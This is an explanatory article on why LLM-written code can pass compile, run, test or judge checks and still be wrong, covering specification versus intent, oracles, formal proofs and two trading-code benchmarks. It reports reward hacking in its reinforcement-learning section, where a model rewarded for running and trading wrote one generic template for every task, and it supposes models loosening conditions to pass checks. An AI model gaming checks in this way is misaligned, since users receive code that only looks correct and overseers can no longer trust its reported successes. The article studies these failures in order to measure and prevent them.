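# Why code written by language models can pass its checks and still be wrong

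## What a passing check can and cannot establish

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. Its training text includes a lot of source code, so it can also write software from a description in plain English. People now use LLMs to write functions, repair bugs, rebuild whole programs and draft trading strategies, and often nobody reads the result closely. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) notes that models produce code faster than people can review it. People therefore usually decide whether to accept the code by running a functional check, an automatic test of whether it compiles, runs or gives expected outputs on chosen inputs.

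A passing check is evidence for a narrower claim than "this code works". The check may cover only a few inputs, or the answers it expects may be wrong. The code may also do exactly what the written request says but not what the person who made the request wanted. To that person, code is valid if it meets the intent behind the request and is fit for its real use, which no functional check measures directly.

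### One function, six claims

Lahiri gives a request that looks too simple to go wrong: take a list of whole numbers and remove duplicates. Someone could make six claims about a program written in reply:

- It compiles.
- It runs.
- It gives the expected output on the inputs somebody tested.
- It meets its specification, the written statement of what the code should do, which may be incomplete or ambiguous.
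- It meets the intent, which is what the person wanted, including whatever the specification leaves unsaid.
- It is fit for its real use.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. A Python function with a misspelled variable name compiles, then crashes when somebody calls it. If the specification is to remove duplicates from a list, a function that always returns an empty list runs without error but gives the wrong answer for [1, 2, 3], which should come back unchanged. A function that returns its input unchanged passes if [1, 2, 3] is the only test, but it fails the specification because it never removes anything.

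The gap between specification and intent is harder to see. According to Lahiri, a typical LLM answers a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers with a one-line program that keeps one copy of each number, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. That is a fair reading of the request, but a person who wanted every repeated number gone expected [1, 3, 4]. No amount of testing against one reading will reveal that the person meant the other.

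Even if the program returns [1, 3, 4], it may be too slow to use. If it compares every number with every other, a list of a million numbers takes about a trillion comparisons. That may be fine for a weekly report but not for a website where a customer is waiting.

(The order is not strictly logical. A program can meet the intent while breaking a badly written specification, for instance. It is still a useful order, because people tend to establish a claim near the top of the list and then act on one near the bottom.)

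In a case described in Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one project into another, crashed on a developer's files. The developer asked the LLM Claude for a repair. Claude wrongly identified a function that calls itself repeatedly as the cause and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a computer that treats such names as identical. The absence of a crash was therefore little evidence that the repair worked. The tool's unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual parts, checked its function more fully and did fail on the new version.

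Even existing source code can be an incomplete specification. Trail of Bits asked three leading models for a Python translation of a one-line C function that adds one to a number. All three gave the obvious translation. But in C, going past the largest number that fits has no defined result, while in Python the number keeps growing. Whether that difference matters depends on what the original programmer was relying on, which the code does not record.

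### Where the expected answer comes from

Somebody or something has to decide that [1, 3, 4] is right. Software testers call this the test oracle, and it can be an expected value, a second program or a human reviewer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that identifies leap years. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle needs a source showing that 1900 was not a leap year. That is easy to find, but for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

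Mughal and Bilal ask what a person could cite to defend the verdict of a test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the program behaved correctly. It might be a written specification, an independent program, an earlier version of the same program, or only an LLM's own knowledge. An oracle that takes the program's current behaviour as correct will catch later changes but never a bug that is already there. In just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle uses no specification. If one model writes both the code and the tests and misreads "remove duplicates", both can contain the same misreading, and the code passes.

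Even with a good oracle, a program can fail on inputs that nobody tried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, the same essay allows exceptions, such as a function with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. A function of two yes-or-no values has only four possible inputs, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38, so a tester has to choose carefully which ones to try.

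Programmers do not always choose good test inputs. One task in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks, is to return only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a solution to this task that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. An extended set of tests that included decimals exposed the error.

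### Building it right and building the right thing

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether they built a program as specified, from validation, which is checking whether they built the right program. Running tests derived from a specification is verification, and the one-copy-of-each program above can pass every such test. Validation requires going back to the person who asked for the program, or to the place where it will run, because the specification may itself be wrong.

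Researchers compare models by the share of programming tasks whose tests they pass. That share is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. The paper gives the example of an exam that students sit without calculators. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model handles awkward numbers. Test suites for code can have the same weakness if they contain only tidy inputs.

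Trading software raises both problems at once. A trading strategy is a rule for when to buy and sell. Historical prices usually come in price bars, each of which gives the first, highest, lowest and last price (the open, high, low and close) for a period such as a minute or a day. A backtest simulates the strategy on past market data. A program steps through old bars in order, applies the rule, and records the trades and the profit or loss. A stop-loss is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, to limit the loss from a bad purchase.

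Suppose a program buys a share at $100 with a stop-loss at $95. The next day the price opens at $101, falls to $94, and closes at $102. A program that compares the day's low with $95 sells the share, while one that looks only at the close keeps it. Both compile, run and place trades, and both fit the request "add a 5% stop-loss", although anyone worried about sudden falls presumably wanted the first. Even that program may be unfit for use. If bad news overnight makes the share open at $90, a real sale happens near $90, so a backtest that records it at $95 understates the loss. Even a flawless backtest measures profit on past prices, which is only a proxy for the future profit the trader cares about.

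### How much a pass is worth

None of this makes a pass meaningless. It makes it a piece of evidence whose strength depends on three numbers. One is the share of programs that were valid before anyone ran the check; call it p. The second is the false accept rate f, the share of invalid programs that pass. The third is the false reject rate r, the share of valid programs that fail. The chance that a program is valid, given that it passed, is then:

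chance valid given a pass = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f]

The probability that a passing program is valid is the number of valid programs that pass divided by the number of all programs that pass. Suppose a check passes 95% of valid programs and 30% of invalid ones. If 600 of 1,000 programs are valid, it passes 570 valid programs and 120 invalid ones, so about 83% of the passing programs are valid. If only 100 of the 1,000 are valid, it passes 95 valid programs and 270 invalid ones, so about 26% of the passing programs are valid.

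The check is the same in both cases. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is valid by 0.95/0.30, or about three, so a program that was unlikely to be valid can still be unlikely to be valid after passing. In the harder case, reducing false accepts helps far more than reducing false rejects. Removing every false reject would raise the share of passing programs that are valid from 26% to only 27%, while cutting false accepts from 30% to 3% would raise it to 78%.

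Outside a benchmark, nobody knows p. The false accept rate of a test suite also varies with the model that wrote the code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared HumanEval's basic tests with the extended ones on code from 17 models. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024. As models improve, their remaining mistakes seem to look more like correct code.

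Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. An example with invented numbers shows the difference, assuming the checks never reject a correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and its errors pass 5% of the time, about 31% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and its errors pass 30% of the time, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. A pass is therefore much better evidence of correctness for the strong model, even though its errors are harder to catch.

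### Retrying until something passes

LLMs make it easy to try again, and a common method is to generate programs until one passes and then submit that one. In the harder case above, where 10% of programs are valid, a single attempt has a 9.5% chance of producing a valid program that passes and a 27% chance of producing an invalid program that passes. The remaining 63.5% of the time, the program fails and the user knows that there is no answer yet. With up to ten attempts, a program almost certainly passes, and the user ends up with a valid program about 26% of the time and an invalid one about 73% of the time.

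Retrying therefore raises the chance of ending up with valid code from 9.5% to at most 26%. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling, and it equals the chance that a passing program is valid, as given by the formula above. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be valid. Iyengar proves that the loss from false accepts, compared with a check that has none, is at most the number of attempts multiplied by the false accept rate. If one invalid program in a thousand passes, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

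The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but real tasks are not. In the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so late passes came mostly from hard tasks, where passes were more often false. A person who sees only the final pass, and not the failures before it, cannot adjust for this. The researchers also assigned a gain of 1 to a correct program and a loss to a wrong one that passed. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computing was assumed to cost nothing. A further worry is that a model that can read the tests and edit its code until they pass is optimising for the tests, which are only a proxy for correctness.

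### Whether formal proof closes the gap

Dijkstra's limit applies to testing but not to formal proof. In languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean, a programmer can state a property in logic and supply a proof that the code has it, which a proof checker then confirms. The proof covers every input the statement allows, including those no tester would think of.

The proof covers only the theorem as stated. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, with a formal specification that says the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Experts miss such omissions too. Lahiri describes a specification, rated "strong" by expert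 reviewers, for finding the elements common to two lists. An empty list satisfies that specification as well.

Sometimes the right property is very hard to write down. Several people have published proofs for leftpad, a small function that pads text to a given width. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) explains that the proofs concern the length of the text as a computer counts it. Users care about the width on the screen, which can be smaller because some scripts use several codes for one visible character. For such text, leftpad adds too little padding even though its proof is correct.

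Evidence from 2026 suggests that LLMs get the statement wrong quite often, and shows how little "verified" can mean on its own. For *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which an LLM writes Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that specifies what must be true of the output. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as that the program finishes, but nothing general about whether its answers are right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance figure, not the system, whose prompt never asked for postconditions. In their own system, every program had to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

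Models that can solve a problem cannot always write a faithful specification for it. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal specifications, rather than solutions, for 581 programming-contest problems. The best model wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of them. The paper illustrates a typical error with a task that asks for the first position of a number in a list and a specification that accepts any position where the number occurs. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether code or text meets a description, missed 26% of the failures that tests had found.

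*VerusEval* (2026) found that specifications whose proofs succeeded rejected 96% of wrong outputs on average, compared with 81% for those whose proofs failed. But the researchers could prove fewer than half of the first group equivalent to a reference version. A specification without an equivalence proof may still be correct, so the share without one is only an upper bound on the share that are wrong.

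Proving code against a formal specification is worthwhile when the specification is correct. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on real bug reports and found flaws in about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test. Giving the model a correct specification to prove its fix against raised the share of bugs it resolved from 85% to 95%. Asking it to write its own specification brought no gain, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

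A proof also depends on things outside it. Ten AI agents wrote a compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed file under a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports testing that library with 105 million automatically generated inputs. The testing found no memory faults in the proved code, which is remarkable for software of this kind, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in a file reader that nobody had proved anything about. The other was in the software that runs every Lean program, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

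No proof checker can verify that a formal statement matches the user's intent, because the intent is not among its inputs. Some tools help with this step. In a tool built by Amster and colleagues, one model translates a formal specification back into English without access to the original request, and a second model compares the two English texts. The tool judged specifications more accurately than a single model that read the request and the specification together. But Lahiri argues that the user is the final authority. He describes a system called TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder.

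## Trading code that runs and places trades: QuantCode-Bench

Few people who want a trading program write a formal specification for it. They describe the idea in ordinary language and usually check the resulting code with a backtest. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, April 2026) measures how well LLMs do under these conditions, using 400 descriptions of trading strategies. A model writes a program for each description, and the program must pass four checks.

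### The tasks and the framework

The researchers took 183 of the descriptions from Reddit, 100 from TradingView (a charting site where traders share strategies), 90 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites and 19 from GitHub. The other eight are synthetic. They extracted each description's indicators (numbers computed from past prices or trading volumes), its conditions for entering and leaving a trade, and any further rules, including implied ones. They rated 197 tasks easy, 116 medium and 87 hard.

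One of the hard tasks, a strategy for trading Snap shares minute by minute, gives an exact threshold for nearly every rule. A medium task from Reddit is much less precise. It calls for buying after the price pulls back to a certain level and then turns upward, but it doesn't specify how large the turn must be, so several different programs could be reasonable implementations. Khoroshilov and colleagues found that vague, conversational descriptions were often harder for models than precise ones, even when the precise ones described more complicated strategies.

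Every program has to use Backtrader, an open-source Python framework for backtesting. According to *Strategy*, a page of Backtrader's documentation, a program first sets up its indicators. Backtrader then calls the program's trading logic at each price bar, but only once every indicator has enough data. For example, a 15-day average needs 15 days of prices. The delay grows when one indicator builds on another. Backtrader's *Operating the platform* gives the example of a 20-bar average of a 25-bar average, which has no value until the 44th bar.

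One easy task asks for a program that buys a fund on the first trading day of each month and sells it on the last. In a backtest, Backtrader fills an ordinary order at the opening price of the next bar. With daily bars, a program that places its buy order on the first trading day therefore buys on the second. To sell on the last trading day, it has to place the order on the trading day before, so it needs to know the trading calendar. A program that makes both trades a day late still runs and trades every month.

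### Four checks

The checks come in a fixed order, and a program that fails one goes no further:

1. The program compiles.
2. It completes a backtest on the benchmark's historical data without crashing.
3. It places at least one trade.
4. An LLM judge agrees that it matches the description.

The third check exists because a program can complete a backtest without its buying conditions ever being met, and a strategy that never trades is usually useless. Only the fourth check uses the description. Khoroshilov and colleagues justify it with the example of a model that is asked for a strategy based on the relative strength index and writes a moving-average crossover instead.

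The relative strength index (RSI) compares the size of a share's recent rises with the size of its recent falls, usually over 14 days, on a scale from 0 to 100. Traders often take a value below 30 to mean that the price has fallen too fast and a value above 70 to mean that it has risen too fast, so a simple RSI strategy buys below 30 and sells above 70. A moving average is the average closing price over a recent period. A crossover strategy buys when a short moving average, such as the 50-day, rises above a long one, such as the 200-day, and sells when it falls back below.

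These strategies often do opposite things. After a steep price fall, the RSI strategy tends to buy, while the crossover strategy tends to sell or stay out. But both compile, run and trade, and the trader couldn't tell from a chart of profits that the model had swapped one for the other.

The judge reads the description and the code, and considers three things:

- whether the program uses the indicators in the description, or equivalent ones
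- whether it implements the main logic for entering and leaving trades
- whether it is a real attempt at this task and not a generic template

Khoroshilov and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss subtle mismatches, and they do not report how often it agrees with human experts. Wang, Wang and He (2026) later found in *MintEval* that the judge can detect when a program uses the wrong strategy, but not when it implements the right one incorrectly. The judge's approval is therefore best read as a sign that the program uses the right kind of strategy.

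### Where programs fail

Khoroshilov and colleagues tested 17 models. The table gives results for the strongest (Claude Opus 4.6), one from the middle of the ranking, and the two weakest. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all tasks on the first attempt. The fifth is the number of programs the judge approved divided by the number that traded.

| Model | Compiles | Runs | Trades | Judge accepts | Accepted, of those that trade |
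|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 75.8 | 98 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.8 | 24.6 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.1 | 23.1 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 57 |

(The paper's introduction puts the best first-attempt score at roughly half of the tasks. That seems to be a mistake, since both the paper's tables and the public leaderboard that Khoroshilov and colleagues maintain give 75.8%.)

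Compiling is very weak evidence that a program works here. Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's programs compiled, but the model lost 75 percentage points to crashes, and fewer than one in twelve of its programs passed all four checks. Across all the models, about half of the crashes happened because Backtrader stores an indicator as a whole series of values, and the programs used the series where they needed only the current value. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely made mistakes of that kind. It lost only 1.8 points to crashes, but it lost 21 points to programs that ran without trading and then another 1.4 to rejections by the judge.

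How strongly a trade suggests that a program is valid depends on the model that wrote it. Among programs that placed trades, the judge accepted nearly all of those by Claude Opus 4.6 but only 57% of those by Qwen3-1.7B. This fits Stroebl and colleagues' finding that passing programs are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since the judge accepted only 91% of those by GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the stronger models. All these percentages probably overstate how much of the code is valid, because the judge misses faulty implementations.

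### What feedback repairs

In a second setting, a model whose program failed a check received the type of error and the system's message and could revise the program, with up to ten attempts in total. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 75.8% of tasks on the first attempt, 95.2% by the third and 97.5% by the fifth, and did not improve after that. By the end it had written a program that placed trades for each of the 400 tasks, and its ten remaining failures were all rejections by the judge. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 14.2%.

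Unlike the blind retrying described earlier, this process gives the model feedback on what went wrong, which it can use to write a better program. But repeated attempts also give a fallible judge more chances to accept a wrong program. The study doesn't separate the two effects, although most of the gain for Claude Opus 4.6 must have come from programs that had previously failed to trade.

Khoroshilov and colleagues conclude that feedback mainly repairs technical errors and does much less to correct misunderstandings of the task. They cite a rise in mismatches with the task, from 2.7% on the first attempt to 23.7% on the last. These figures are not comparable, because the first is a share of all attempts, including successful ones, and the second is a share of failed runs only.

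The paper's outcome tables allow a fairer comparison. On the first attempt, 48.2% of programs succeeded and the judge rejected 2.7%, so rejections made up about 5% of failures (2.7/51.8). After feedback, 81.8% succeeded and the judge rejected 5.6%, so rejections made up about 31% of failures (5.6/18.2). The tables also show how many programs reached the judge.

| Judge's rejections as a share of | First attempt | After feedback |
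|---|---|---|
| All runs | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Failed runs | 5% | 31% |
| Programs that reached the judge | 5% | 6% |

Rejections by the judge make up a much larger share of the failures after feedback, mostly because feedback removed so many of the other failures. Feedback also raised the share of programs that reached the judge from 51% to 87%. The judge rejected about the same share of those programs before and after feedback. This is consistent with the researchers' view that feedback does little for misunderstandings, but it does not support their stronger claim that such failures "accumulate".

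The size of the increase is also uncertain because the paper's tables don't fully agree. The 31% from the outcome table and the 23.7% from the error table should be equal. Averaging the 17 models' scores gives about 24%, and an overall success rate of 75.9%, compared with 81.8% in the outcome table. On any of these figures, the judge accounts for a much larger share of failures after feedback than before.

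### When a faithful program should not trade

On the first attempt, 17.8% of all programs ran without placing a trade. Khoroshilov and colleagues attribute this to buying conditions that were too strict or unrealistic, a lack of price history, and errors in turning the indicators into code. Only the last is clearly a flaw in the program. If the description sets a condition that the market never met, a program that follows it correctly should place no trades. A price history too short to calculate a 200-day average is a problem with the test.

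Reuters' *S&P 500's 'death cross' may not be as ominous as it sounds* reported in April 2025 that the S&P 500's 50-day average had dropped below its 200-day average for the first time since 1 February 2023. Suppose a trader asks for a program that buys when the 50-day average crosses above the 200-day average and sells when it crosses back below, and the backtest runs from March 2023 to March 2025. The averages never cross in that period, so a correct program places no trades and fails the third check.

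Suppose the model misreads the request and writes a program that buys whenever the 50-day average is above the 200-day average, whether or not it has just crossed. That program buys as soon as both averages are available, so it passes the check that the faithful program failed.

Nobody has measured how many of the 17.8% were false rejects of this kind. They may be rare when the price history has many bars. Wang and colleagues generated 15,000 candidate reference programs and ran them on two years of 15-minute Bitcoin prices, and only 63 never traded. But two years of daily prices contain only about 500 bars, so a strategy that waits for an unusual event may have few chances to trade.

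Feedback could make the problem worse. A model told that its program placed no trades can look for a bug or loosen the buying condition until the program trades. Claude Opus 4.6 eventually produced a program that placed trades for each of the 400 tasks. If any description, followed exactly, would have produced no trades on the benchmark's data, the model must have departed from it to pass the third check. The judge might have detected the change, but it could easily have missed a detail like a shifted threshold.

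### Rewarding a model for running and trading

Khoroshilov and colleagues also used the checks to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward depended only on whether the code ran and placed a trade, the model tended to write the same template whatever the task. The template traded on the historical data but had nothing to do with the description. The behaviour stopped once the researchers added the judge's verdict to the reward.

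The template worked because the first three checks don't use the task description, so a program that passes them for one task also passes them for any other task with the same market data. One crossover strategy could pass all three for an RSI request, a monthly calendar strategy and every other task that uses that data.

This helps explain why running and trading looked like fairly good evidence in the main results, where the judge accepted about 95% of the programs that traded. Those models' programs were generally attempts at the requested strategy, so one that traded was usually the right kind. Training against the checks removed that tendency. In the previous section's formula, the checks stayed the same while p, the share of programs that were valid to begin with, fell sharply.

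QuantCode-Bench describes this experiment in only a few sentences and gives no numbers, so it isn't clear how often the template appeared or how thoroughly the judge suppressed it. The judge is also a proxy, so a model trained to satisfy it might learn to write code that looks right to a reader but behaves wrongly in the market. That would be harder to detect than a repeated template.

### Profit, and a model trained for the task

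QuantCode-Bench requires a program to place a trade but not to make a profit. *QuantCode Model* (Chernysh, Ekhtibarov and Zmitrovich, 2026), a follow-up by three of the benchmark's creators, gives two reasons for leaving profit out. A program can carry out a trader's idea exactly and still lose money during the backtest. And if profit counted towards success, a model could do better by ignoring a poor request and writing a different strategy, so the benchmark would measure skill at finding strategies instead of implementing them. The researchers warn that a high score is therefore no evidence that a strategy makes money or is suitable for real trading.

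Their study, from September 2026, tested whether extra training could improve a model's results on the benchmark. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in two stages. First it learned to continue trading code from a GitHub collection of five to six billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Then it trained on about 800 realistic requests, each paired with a Backtrader program that had passed validation, including a check that it ran. GPT-5.4 acted as the judge.

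| Version of the model | Runs | Trades | Judge accepts | Judge accepts within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 47.5 |
| After training on trading code | 53.8 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| After further training on request–program pairs | 83.5 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 79.5 |

(The last column comes from separate runs with feedback, which is how 32.5 can be lower than 33.0.)

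The 800 pairs helped far more than the billions of tokens of code. Chernysh and colleagues suggest that training on code makes a model familiar with the framework but doesn't teach it to turn a request into a program. Their figures are consistent with this. The first stage raised the share of programs that traded by 8.3 points but the share that the judge accepted by only 5.2, so counting only trades would overstate the benefit of that stage. Programs that traded without matching the request rose from 0.7% of tasks to 3.8% after the first stage, then fell to 1.8% after the second.

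The first stage also left the model almost unable to improve with feedback. In the runs with feedback, it solved 32.3% of tasks on the first attempt and 32.5% after ten, while the original model went from 22.3% to 47.5%. Chernysh and colleagues think that training on raw code weakened the model's ability to follow instructions in a conversation, though they did not test this explanation.

Some of the improvement might come from overlap between the training data and the benchmark. The researchers kept the benchmark's tasks out of the 800 pairs, but they drew the requests from Reddit, Stack Exchange and GitHub, which also supplied most of the benchmark. They acknowledge that the code from GitHub needs stricter filtering.

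A more practical problem appeared when they prepared the model for use in a plugin for software developers, where it has to operate tools by writing commands in a fixed format. Both trained versions often left these commands incomplete, so the plugin could not carry them out and the work stalled. The benchmark had not revealed this problem because it extracts a program from the model's ordinary text and never requires a command in that format. More training fixed the format in informal checks, but the better of the two repaired versions solved only 16.3% of about 200 tasks from real trading-software projects, compared with 23.7% for the original model.

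## Trading code compared with a correct version, bar by bar

QuantCode-Bench has no correct program to compare with a model's program, so its last check relies on a judge that reads the code. MintEval, the October 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has a reference implementation for every task, meaning a program that is treated as correct. It measures how closely the model's program trades like the reference.

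### Starting from the answer

Most benchmarks start with a request, and somebody then has to work out the right answer. Wang and colleagues went in the other direction:

1. Software assembles a reference strategy from a library of building blocks. A simple strategy might join a rule for buying to a stop-loss.
2. An automatic translation turns the finished program into an informal message of the kind a trader might send.
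3. The model under test writes its own program from that message.
4. Both programs run on the same prices with the same trading costs, and the benchmark compares what they do at each bar.

All 800 tasks use 15-minute bars of Bitcoin priced in Tether, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The reference program exists before the message, so nobody has to work out the right trades by hand. But if the translation into a message drops a detail, the model is penalized for missing it.

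MintEval compares programs by their actions rather than their profits, because two programs can earn the same amount in different ways. If both buy at $100, one may sell at $105 as the price rises, while the other holds while the price climbs to $120 and sells when it falls back to $105. Their profits are identical, but the second program carried the risk for much longer. Comparing the programs' text wouldn't work either, since very different code can produce identical trades and one misplaced line can change every trade.

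### Scoring the agreement

Many strategies spend most of their time without a position. Suppose a reference program is in the market for 5% of all bars. A program that never trades would then agree with it 95% of the time. MintEval avoids this by counting only active bars, which are the bars on which at least one of the two programs is in the market. Its score, ActionMatch, is the share of those bars on which the programs do the same thing:

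ActionMatch = active bars on which the programs agree / all active bars

The program that never trades now scores zero. A program that agrees with the reference on every active bar has reproduced the strategy exactly. MintEval counts a program as a silent failure if it compiles and runs but has an ActionMatch below 0.9, meaning it disagrees with the reference on more than 10% of active bars.

For example, a trader asks for a stop-loss 2% below the entry price, and the program buys at $100, so the stop should be at $98. Over five bars, the price closes at $100, $99, $98.20, $97.30 and $96.50. The correct program sets the stop once, when it buys, while the faulty one resets it at every bar to 2% below the latest close.

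| Bar | Close | Correct stop | Correct program | Faulty stop | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 98.00 | buys | 98.00 | buys |
| 2 | 99.0 | 98.00 | holds | 98.00 | holds |
| 3 | 98.2 | 98.00 | holds | 97.02 | holds |
| 4 | 97.3 | 98.00 | sells | 96.24 | holds |
| 5 | 96.5 | none | out | 95.35 | holds |

(The faulty stop shown for each bar from the second onwards is the one set at the previous close.)

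The programs agree on three of the five active bars, so ActionMatch is 0.6 and the faulty program is a silent failure. No single fall in the example is as large as 2%, so the faulty program never sells. If the price kept losing 1% per bar, it would be down about 39% after 50 bars, and the faulty program would still be holding.

Wang and colleagues describe this error, in which the program re-anchors the stop to the current price. A backtest runs the trading logic again at every bar, so the line that sets the stop has to sit inside the part that runs only at the moment of purchase. The error is easy to make because one wrong level of indentation can put the line outside that part. The program still compiles, runs and trades, and its stop-loss works in some tests. For example, if the price drops 3% in one bar, the faulty and correct versions both sell.

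The faulty program fails to keep the entry price, which it needs later. This makes no difference for the first three bars. By the fifth bar the score is 3/5, or 0.6, and if the slow decline continued to the twentieth bar, it would be 3/20, or 0.15. This kind of error is more likely to show the longer a program has to keep a value.

Wang and colleagues therefore sort their tasks by state span, their term for how long a program must carry a value forward. They measure it by running the reference program rather than reading the message, because state span has little to do with how long or detailed the message is. The short instruction "Put a 2% stop on it" may require the program to store one price for days, while a long message full of indicator settings may require it to store very little.

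### How often the models got it right

The best of the cheaper models had an average ActionMatch of 0.544, and none of them reproduced more than 8.7% of the tasks exactly. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, averaged 0.889 on a subset of 200 tasks that Wang and colleagues chose to cover the range of state spans.

All 200 of its programs compiled. It reproduced 115 of the strategies exactly (57.5%) and failed silently on 55 (27.5%). The other 30 programs departed slightly from the reference.

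These figures also show roughly how bad the silent failures were. An average of 0.889 over 200 tasks is a total of about 178. The 115 exact programs contribute 115 of that, and the 30 near misses contribute between 27 and 30. That leaves 33 to 36 for the 55 silent failures, an average of 0.60 to 0.65. On average, then, a silent failure fell well below the 0.9 line and differed from the reference on more than a third of the bars that counted.

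Every program this model wrote compiled, so compiling gave no indication of whether a program was right. The threshold matters less than it might seem. The strictest one, which counts anything short of exact agreement as a failure, would raise the failure rate from 27.5% to 42.5%.

### Right strategy, wrong program

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models were misreading the message by giving them a menu of the building blocks, and the models identified the right strategy almost every time. Yet 79.2% of the compiled programs whose specification the model had read correctly still disagreed with the reference on more than 10% of active bars. Claude Opus 5.5 was not in this test, so the figure describes weaker models, and the share for Opus 5.5 could be far lower.

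The re-anchored stop is neither a technical error nor a misunderstanding of the task, the two categories that Khoroshilov and colleagues used for failures in QuantCode-Bench. The code includes the stop-loss that the trader wanted, and the model could probably explain what a stop-loss is. Because nothing crashes, the feedback loop has no error message to send back, so the model could retry ten times without getting any sign that the stop is wrong.

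The 79.2% figure has a weakness, because picking "stop-loss" from a menu does not settle how the stop should work. The program might compare the stop with the bar's lowest price or with its close, and it might sell at once or at the next open. Some of the models may have read the message correctly but made different choices from the reference where the message gave no detail. The menu test rules out cruder misreadings but not these differences.

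### What the judge let through

Wang and colleagues then took the judge from QuantCode-Bench, with its instructions unchanged, and showed it programs that MintEval had already found to be silent failures. The judge accepted all 55 of those by Claude Opus 5.5. It also accepted all 120 that it assessed from GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model. (Another 26 GPT-5.4-mini runs went unjudged.)

The judge rejected all seven programs the researchers showed it that were written for a different task, so it was not simply approving everything. A program with a re-anchored stop meets the judge's criteria because it has the right indicators and recognisable logic, and is plainly an attempt at the task.

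The judge's failure to catch any of the 55 silent failures from Claude Opus 5.5 is much stronger evidence than its rejection of all seven wrong-task programs. If it could catch even 5% of such silent failures, it would have had only about a 6% chance of missing all 55. But a judge that caught only two-thirds of wrong-task programs would still reject all seven about 6% of the time.

In the formula from the first section, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is valid by (1 − r)/f, where r is the false reject rate and f is the false accept rate. If f is 1, this factor is at most 1, so once a program is clearly an attempt at the right strategy, this judge's approval gives no further reason to think that it trades correctly. The judge's low rejection rate in QuantCode-Bench is therefore hard to interpret, because the programs it accepted may have been correct or it may have failed to detect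 their errors.

Language models can review code better than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues used the judge's default model, Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025. Chernysh and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the same job, and MintEval did not test that version. More recent evidence from outside trading is much more favourable. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. The models wrongly accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. They also rejected 4% to 6% of the correct ones, depending on whether the prompt asked for an explanation and a repair.

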